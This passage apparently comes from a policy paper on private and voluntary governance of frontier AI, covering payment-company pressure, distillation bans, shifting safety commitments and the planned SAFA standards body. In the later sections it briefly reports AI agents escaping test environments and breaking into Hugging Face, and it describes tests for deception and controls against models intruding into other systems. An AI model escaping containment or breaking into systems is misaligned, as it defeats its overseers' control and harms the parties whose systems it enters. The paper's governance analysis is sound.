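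Law influenced these decisions even though no regulator was involved. Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company, and such laws gave them a shared vocabulary for discussing the problem at work. They had more difficulty with harms that fit no established category. A researcher on military AI, for instance, worried more about statistical bias inside a weapon than about whom his customers chose to aim it at.

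### Payment companies and app stores

When nobody inside the chain enforces a rule, a company outside it sometimes can. Two cases involving sexual images of real people had very different outcomes.

Civitai is a website where people share image models, including add-ons that let a model generate images of a particular person. Its rules already forbade sexual images of real people, but it hosted add-ons that made such images easy to produce elsewhere. In the spring of 2025, payment companies objected to its sexual content. Civitai banned several extreme categories, but its card processor still withdrew in May because the site would not remove all adult material. That month Civitai banned every model depicting a real person and told its users that other payment companies would not consider working with it otherwise.

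The payment companies achieved in weeks what the licences on the underlying models had not. But that same month the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and Civitai cited the new law as well as the payment problem. The ban also covered harmless images of celebrities, and artists who made lawful adult pictures lost a way to be paid and had no right of appeal.

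In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned add-ons to Hugging Face. A payment company can pressure only sites that need its services, so people who share models for free can move to sites that don't.

The second case began in the last days of 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. xAI had bought X in March 2025, as the map by Cen and colleagues shows, so one company made the model, ran it and owned the platform where the pictures spread.

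Apple and Google could have removed the X and Grok apps from their stores, the strongest sanction available to them. Google's rules forbid apps that claim to undress people, and three US senators wrote to both companies on 9 January 2026 asking them to act. Neither company removed the apps, though they may have put pressure on xAI in private.

Governments acted faster. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the senators' letter, Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general opened another. X had first limited image generation to paying subscribers, who could still use it for the same abuse. In mid-January, after the blocks and investigations had begun, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The EU later banned AI systems of this kind.

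Apple and Google had rules that fitted the case and the technical means to apply them. They probably kept X because removing it would have angered millions of customers and one of the richest men in the world, whereas a payment company loses almost nothing by dropping a small website. Two cases can't establish a general pattern, but they suggest that private gatekeepers are most willing to punish the companies that matter least to them. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, since the developers of the most capable models are among the largest and best-connected companies in the chain.

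### A ban on training rivals

Developers badly want to enforce one usage rule, which forbids customers to use a model's answers to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Klyman noted in 2024 that developers were using their policies to keep out competitors as well as to prevent harm. The rule against distillation is a good test of what a contract can do, because the developer itself bears the loss when a customer breaks it.

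A contract gives the developer little protection. A rival could open 1,000 accounts under different names and ask 1,000 questions a day from each, collecting a million answers daily, while each account looks much like a busy business customer's. If the developer closes 100 accounts, the rival can open 100 more or buy access through a reseller. The developer could sue, but it would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then persuade a court in the rival's country to enforce the judgment. By then the rival may already have released a model trained on the answers.

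American developers now depend on their government for help with this problem. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An accusation alone does not stop copying, but a government can follow it with trade restrictions or diplomatic pressure, which a company cannot impose when its contract is breached.

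*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in July talks Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. The American companies object to a breach of their private terms. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

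American developers are also in an awkward position to complain about unauthorised copying. The map by Cen and colleagues includes a lawsuit in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of illegally downloading more than 20,000 songs, and a German court's finding that OpenAI infringed copyright in training its models. Songs and chatbot answers may deserve different legal protection, but a developer that has ignored other people's terms has a weaker case for asking them to respect its own.

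Of the usage rules discussed here, the ban on distillation has the most determined private enforcers. They have skilled staff, control over their own servers and a strong financial motive, but they still needed the state to confront rivals abroad. A ban on sexual deepfakes or malware relies on the same accounts and contracts, usually with much less money behind it.

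## Voluntary commitments as US regulation advanced and retreated, 2023 to May 2026

American developers now ask their government for help against distillation, but the government has changed course several times on whether to regulate them. These changes allow a rough test of the shadow of hierarchy. If the threat of law sustains private rules, companies should promise more when a law looks likely and less when it doesn't.

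| Period | Governments | Companies | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–October 2023 | Senators discussed licences; Biden ordered developers to report on the largest models | Made the White House commitments; founded the Frontier Model Forum | Yes |
| May–August 2024 | The EU's AI Act entered into force; California's legislature passed SB 1047 | Made the Seoul commitments; two agreed to government testing | Yes |
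| September–October 2024 | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 | Anthropic loosened parts of its safety policy | Partly |
| January–February 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order | Several published their first safety frameworks; Google dropped a pledge on weapons | Mostly not |
| April–May 2025 | The House voted to block state AI laws for ten years | OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their policies | Yes |
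| July–September 2025 | The Senate rejected the block; EU duties began; California enacted SB 53 | Most large developers accepted the EU's code; xAI removed its capability thresholds | Partly |
| December 2025–February 2026 | Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws; New York enacted the RAISE Act | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Unclear |
| April–May 2026 | The White House prepared a voluntary testing scheme, then postponed it | Anthropic restricted a powerful model; three more developers agreed to testing | Partly |

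Only three of the eight periods clearly fit, and in most of the others companies moved in both directions at once.

### Commitments made under a rising threat

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the first White House commitments on 21 July 2023. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an association that supports safety research and publishes advice on good practice. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. Unlike the nuclear industry's INPO, the forum does not inspect or rank its members.

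Senators were discussing licences for AI models at the time. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Chatham House describes the order's binding constraints on model development as minimal, so companies probably worried more about a law that might follow than about the order itself.

OpenAI was already doing some of what it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, with outside experts attacking it, and had recently begun to pay people who reported security flaws. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months before the commitments. The threat of a US law may have spread these practices to other companies, but it poorly explains why OpenAI adopted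 them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that future laws might draw on it.

This motive is nearly the opposite of the one in the formal models, where a company adopts a voluntary rule to prevent legislation. A company's account of its own motives deserves some caution, but Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which made such frameworks mandatory in California.

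At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The threat of US regulation was only one of the pressures on them, since Britain and South Korea hosted the summit and the EU had agreed on its AI Act five months earlier. One company, Zhipu AI, signed even though it was Chinese and had little to fear from legislators in Washington or Sacramento, but two years later it still had not published a framework.

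California came closest to a binding US law that year. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August to let a federal body test their models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

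### Frameworks that outlasted Biden's order

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Companies that feared only a federal rule now had less reason to keep the commitments they had made in Seoul. Yet three weeks later, around the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks, xAI released a draft and Google DeepMind updated its framework. Wildeford took this as a sign that the industry was serious (*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*).

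A company can keep a promise after the threat that prompted it has passed, because staff have already done much of the work and journalists are waiting for the result. The theory should therefore allow for some delay, but it doesn't specify how long. A nine-month delay would make the theory fit this case, but if the delay can be any length, almost no sequence of events could count against it.

Existing law may also have played a part. Wildeford points out that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most large developers test for dangerous capabilities and one does not, a victim's lawyer can cite the others' testing as evidence of negligence. Revoking an executive order did not reduce that legal risk.

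Cooperation on testing and security also continued. The federal testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Börzel expects companies to supply this kind of club good because it protects the members.

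In February 2025, within the same weeks, Google withdrew a different pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. It had promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after employees protested against its military work. Because the pressure for this pledge came from staff rather than legislators, its withdrawal is better evidence about the shadow of the community than about the shadow of hierarchy. By then Google had dismissed employees who protested against a cloud contract with Israel.

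### Two Senate hearings

Altman reversed his advice on licensing between his Senate testimony in May 2023 and his testimony in May 2025. In 2023, he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away", according to PBS's *Watch live* (2023). In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process like the EU's would be to America's chances in the AI race. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous", according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

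ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls this a significant U-turn. Altman had reversed his position on licensing, but he had not turned against all regulation. When another senator asked minutes later whether self-regulation was sufficient, he said no. He thought some policy was good but had become more afraid that it could go too far. He wanted the industry to work out its own standards first, which a government body could then adopt.

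When a senator asked the witnesses whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support the development of standards, Altman replied "I don't think we need it", though he added that it could help. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the chief executives of the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave all said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). But Smith also warned against requiring approval before release, although in 2023 his company had proposed licences for the most capable models.

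The shadow of hierarchy, meaning the threat of state legislation, is one possible explanation for the change. A company that expects a law gains by helping to write it, and has less reason to ask for one once the threat has passed. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, when the threat in California was at its height and Trump had not yet won the election. Competition could also explain the change. In 2023 a licence would have burdened the companies trailing OpenAI more than OpenAI itself, but by 2025 it had strong Chinese rivals that no American agency could license. The audience matters too, since Cruz had opened the second hearing by attacking European-style regulation.

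### Exceptions for competitors

Developers were also rewriting their policies while executives were changing their testimony. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Some changes look like ordinary learning from experience. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also admitted that its latest round had been three days late.

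Learning does less to explain why developers made exceptions for competition. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace how Anthropic's exception grew. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025.

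Anthropic's version appeared about two weeks after the veto of SB 1047. The company must have drafted much of the new policy while the bill was still pending, so the timing supports the theory less than it appears to.

Anthropic also narrowed its stricter security standard on 14 May 2025, so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. The critical article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that evaluators had found this model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic argued that many users getting around the model's safeguards posed a greater danger than theft of the weights by the few employees capable of it. Anthropic may be right, but a company that changes a rule days before having to meet it can't expect outsiders to take its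 explanation on trust.

By this time the threat of regulation had moved to the states. In May 2025 *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a hearing paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, argued that California could lead while Washington was dismantling federal efforts to regulate AI. The House of Representatives voted that month to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the measure. California enacted SB 53 in September. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.

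The federal retreat gave some states a reason to act, and a developer in California faced a growing threat of state regulation as the threat of federal regulation receded. The theory can't make a clear prediction for this period unless someone decides how much weight to give each threat.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic made the largest change to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions implied that it would stop developing a model if it could not keep the risks acceptable. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against government hackers, for example, moved from the company's own commitments to its industry recommendations.

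Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both depend on its competitors and apply to a model that could replace or greatly speed up a large team of top researchers. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and it can't match them.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to reach that level together. If both rivals have strong safeguards, Anthropic has to match them before it continues. If only one does, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. One rival with weak safeguards is therefore enough to release Anthropic from having to wait. This arrangement resembles the conditional restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it requires strong evidence about rivals' safety,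 which they rarely publish.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was scientific uncertainty about risk. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models arrive before the results. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

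Anthropic's second reason for weakening its promise was the lack of regulation, specifically that no law would restrain its competitors. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. On this account, companies value a law as an assurance that others will also be careful. Citing the lack of regulation seems to confirm the shadow of hierarchy, but Anthropic did not say that it had stopped fearing a law.

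The threat and assurance explanations both predict that companies will weaken their promises when regulation recedes, so the timing of the changes can't show which is right. Companies' lobbying is better evidence, because a company that fears a law should oppose it, while one that wants assurance should support it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the assurance explanation. But Williams and Freund object that Anthropic has done less to obtain stronger regulation than its own argument implies it should.

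They also think the lost promise was weaker than it looked, since the exception for competitors had always made it conditional and they had doubted that Anthropic would really pause. The company kept all its existing safeguards. Another fault of the old policy was that crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive measures, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Even so, they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks may imitate Anthropic and weaken theirs without adding anything in return.

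Anthropic added more disclosure, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund find that these reports broadly match what developers must already provide under SB 53 and what signatories provide under the EU's code. SB 53 had taken effect less than eight weeks before Anthropic's change. Anthropic expanded a practice that the law already largely required and dropped its promise to pause, which SB 53 does not require.

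California's law may have encouraged developers to make more cautious promises, because the state can penalise a large developer that violates its own framework. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document. It says this keeps its voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks, but the separation also gives it more freedom to revise that policy.

### Restraint before the threat

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this announcement alarmed officials and prompted the White House to reconsider its opposition to safety measures. In this case private restraint came before the threat of regulation and helped to produce it. The limited release is the best evidence from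 these three years that a developer will give up sales without pressure from legislators. Anthropic may also have feared lawsuits or public anger if criminals used the model to attack a hospital.

On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements fit the theory because officials were again considering regulation, but the parties may have begun negotiating before the alarm over Mythos.

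The White House then planned an order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. One presidential adviser suggested going further, with a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary plan. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before the signing ceremony, after calls from Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Musk's company xAI had signed its own testing agreement sixteen days earlier.

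Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The fear was reasonable, since California and New York had already turned voluntary safety frameworks into law. The simplest formal model, with its $10 million test and $40 million law, leaves out this possibility. A successful test shows legislators that testing is practical. If it raises the chance of the law from 30% to 40%, the developer has spent $10 million and added $4 million to the law's expected cost. The order Trump signed on 2 June was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing.

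### Causes that a timeline cannot separate

Competition explains the exceptions for rivals better than the threat of law does. It may also have influenced both regulation and the companies' voluntary commitments. When Trump postponed the May order, he said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, and Google had cited competition when it dropped its weapons pledge. If rivalry with China made politicians less willing to regulate and companies less willing to slow down, laws and promises would weaken together even if neither affected the other.

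Pressure to earn a return on investment grew over the same years. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. That pressure could explain a gradual loosening of safety policies, but not why several companies published their first frameworks in early 2025 or why Anthropic held back a valuable model a year later.

EU regulation could explain why frameworks survived the change of president. The EU delayed parts of the AI Act but not the rules for general-purpose models, and Chatham House reports that most major AI companies agreed to follow the EU's code. Developers with European customers therefore had a reason to keep publishing safety documents regardless of US policy. EU regulation explains the weakening of their promises less well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about five months before the EU's enforcement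 powers began, when pressure from the EU should have been growing.

Companies also influenced governments. Executives argued in the Senate against licensing and helped stop the May 2026 order, so the threat of regulation weakened partly because companies wanted it to. Anyone comparing dates can easily mistake that result for a cause.

The sample of companies is also small, and a dozen developers that copied one framework do not provide a dozen independent observations. Researchers must also judge whether each revision strengthened or weakened a policy, and Anthropic's 2026 version did both. Even a correct reading of every document would show only what companies promised, not how they behaved.

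The timeline does count against the simplest version of the theory, in which private rules collapse as soon as the federal threat disappears. To measure a threat's effect, researchers would need to compare companies that a pending bill would cover with similar companies that it would not. SB 1047 offered a chance to do this because it would have applied only to models above the $100 million threshold. If the threat mattered, developers above that line should have strengthened their policies while the bill was pending and relaxed them after the veto, compared with developers just below it. Competition and scientific learning affected both groups, so they couldn't easily explain a difference. But few companies trained models near that cost in 2024, and most of them had not yet published a framework.

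## The industry standards body and the White House accord, June to December 2026

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made federal testing of frontier models voluntary, so common standards would have to come from elsewhere. At that month's G7 summit, AI executives offered to help write them. OpenAI backed Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria for auditors, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. A cloud company, a model developer and an application builder could then rely on one another's test results instead of repeating the tests. OpenAI also wanted a stronger federal testing body.

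In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, made a more ambitious proposal. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals and monitors the markets for manipulation. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, but a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

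In Hassabis's version, industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Any model that scored above a threshold on the body's benchmarks would count as "frontier". Its developer would voluntarily share it up to 30 days before release, a third of the time in the plan the White House had postponed in May. The body would test for cyberattack skills, biological threats and signs of deception, and update its tests about every three months. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

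Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios that his talks with the administration were going well and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). A week later, Kahn reported that support was growing (*A FINRA for AI?*, 2026).

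Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted more state power from the start. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preferred model, a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, to the Federal Aviation Administration.

### A standards body loses its government

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) reports that the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since Huang is an informal adviser to the president. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

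On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models because AI was speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he warned that some of this coordination would need government support. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed his call. Trump rejected it, saying a slowdown would let China get ahead.

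The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing the body before Amodei's essay. Its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they planned to set up the body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

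SAFA would support independent testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. This could fix one problem that auditors of those commitments found, since a promise to "protect children" means little without a definition of what counts as keeping it.

In September, the working group disagreed over whether SAFA should test models itself or leave this to CAISI, the federal testing body, which some members considered too poorly resourced. The group was discussing possible leaders for SAFA, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Nobody had said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. Without penalties, it might end up closer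 to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes advice, than to FINRA, which can bar brokers from the industry.

Reports conflict on whether SAFA has launched, but the better evidence suggests it is still a plan. In September, OpenAI confirmed only that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The companies' target dates run into 2027. There is therefore no record yet of SAFA failing a model or disciplining a member, and its merits can only be argued from its design.

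### Four layers of control

Trump, who had called safety warnings a "hoax", summoned AI executives to the White House at the end of September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) links the meeting to a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and to OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of its latest model over safety concerns.

The meeting on 29 September produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document whose subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

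- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

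The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but the companies will take them either way.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su among those who attended but did not sign. The missing signatures from Microsoft and Amazon matter for the supply chain because the two companies rent out much of the computing power on which other companies' models run. Google and Nvidia did sign, but nothing in the four layers obliges a chip seller or a compute provider to refuse a careless customer. The accord applies within each company and makes no use of the pressure that one company can put on another.

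Its auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designs a filter to block 60% of requests for malware and an auditor finds that it does, the filter passes, although four requests in ten get through. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so another developer could pass with a filter that blocks only 30%.

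On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set some dates, as CNA reported (the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI):

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
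| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. Those standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. Still, the accord's dates make it easier to check than most earlier promises. By February, anyone will be able to ask Meta or xAI to name its auditor, and a refusal would cast doubt on the company's compliance.

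An auditor hired by the company it evaluates may not be independent. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting it, even if its staff are honest. Accountants who audit companies have the same conflict, but they work under a public regulator and can lose their licences.

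### Who could enforce a moral obligation

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to enforce the joint commitment. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the commission could hold companies to their public promises. The FTC has long used the federal ban on deceptive business practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A private promise would then carry some legal weight without a new AI statute.

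How much weight a commitment carries depends on its wording. If a developer announces in January that it has hired an independent auditor when it has not, the FTC can cite a false statement of fact. If the developer promised "robust" controls and fell short, the word is too vague to prove much. A promise to "aim to" hold a board meeting commits a company to hardly anything.

The law is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A deception case concerns misled customers, but the people most at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the product. In most cases the commission can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates it. It also can't act against Microsoft or Amazon, which made no promise under the accord.

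Political will is doubtful too. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. Private plaintiffs or state attorneys general might use similar consumer laws, though they would face the same problem with vague wording. If one of these cases succeeded, it would show that private norms can be enforced through general law, but that enforcement would still depend on the state.

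### Promises in Paris and London

Soon after the American accord, other governments obtained promises of their own from companies. In November, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain joined ten companies in the Paris call, which Government.nl published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. They also promised to follow common technical standards, which goes further than the promise in the accord to meet and discuss them.

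Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere signed the declaration, but Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments. The declaration remains open to new endorsements.

On 4 December King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch of ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, had published them after two months of confidential talks. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that under the principles AI must be safe and honest by design and stay under human control. Developers and those who deploy their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, according to The National's *King Charles leads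 push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles are one of the few recent texts to address the supply chain directly, but they don't specify how to divide that responsibility.

Reports disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them but that none formally signed. Whether they signed makes little difference, because the principles include no reporting duty and no penalty. Neither report names Meta or xAI among the participants.

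Meta therefore accepted the accord, which lets each company set its own controls, but stayed out of the Paris call, which includes common standards. Google did the same, but it is also helping to set up SAFA, so it can't have stayed out of the Paris call because it objects to common standards in general. Börzel's warning that companies may bargain a rule down to the lowest common denominator seems to fit Meta's choices better than Google's.

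### What the state contributes in each design

People often call all of these schemes "self-regulation", but they need very different things from a government.

| Design | What the state contributes | Who has to take part | Cost of refusing or failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA as planned | Only ordinary law, such as contracts | Nobody | Undecided |
| White House accord | A presidential signature, meetings and dates | Nobody | Bad publicity, perhaps an FTC case |
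| Dean Ball's certification | Licences for certifiers, and protection from some lawsuits | Nobody | No protection from those lawsuits |
| FINRA | A duty to join, approval of rules and review of penalties | Nearly all US brokers | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Hassabis's final stage | Oversight, help with tests and control of the market | Developers of frontier models for the US market | No US release of the model |
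| FRONTIER Act | A duty to submit models to independent evaluators | Developers that the bill covers | A breach of federal law |

FINRA is a weak precedent for SAFA because its power comes largely from government backing, which SAFA lacks. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of business, whereas a developer that resigned from SAFA could keep selling its models. The SEC also approves most of FINRA's rules in advance and hears appeals from members it has punished. In the formal model of such bodies, the industry organisation investigates about twice as many suspicious results when a government could otherwise step in.

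Hassabis's original proposal was closer to FINRA because it began with a voluntary stage, which was meant to show that the tests worked, and ended with a legal requirement to pass them. SAFA has only the voluntary stage, though Congress could add the requirement later.

In the policy analyst Dean Ball's 2025 framework, a government licenses private bodies to set standards and audit developers. To encourage developers to join, the framework would protect certified ones from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Suppose certification costs $20 million. A developer that expects such lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year would join. If courts seldom hold developers responsible and the expected cost is only $5 million, the developer would stay out because certification costs more than the protection is worth.

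So Ball's scheme also relies on the threat of state action, but from judges instead of legislators. That threat may be growing. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of uncertainty over which laws apply. This uncertainty makes protection from liability more valuable, but that protection would leave victims with the losses. For example, a hospital that lost money in an attack by a criminal using a certified model could not recover the loss from the developer, even if the certifier had been lax.

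The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would instead require developers by law to submit new models to independent evaluators, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supports the bill. InfoCom also reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are preparing a Senate bill that would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before models are released.

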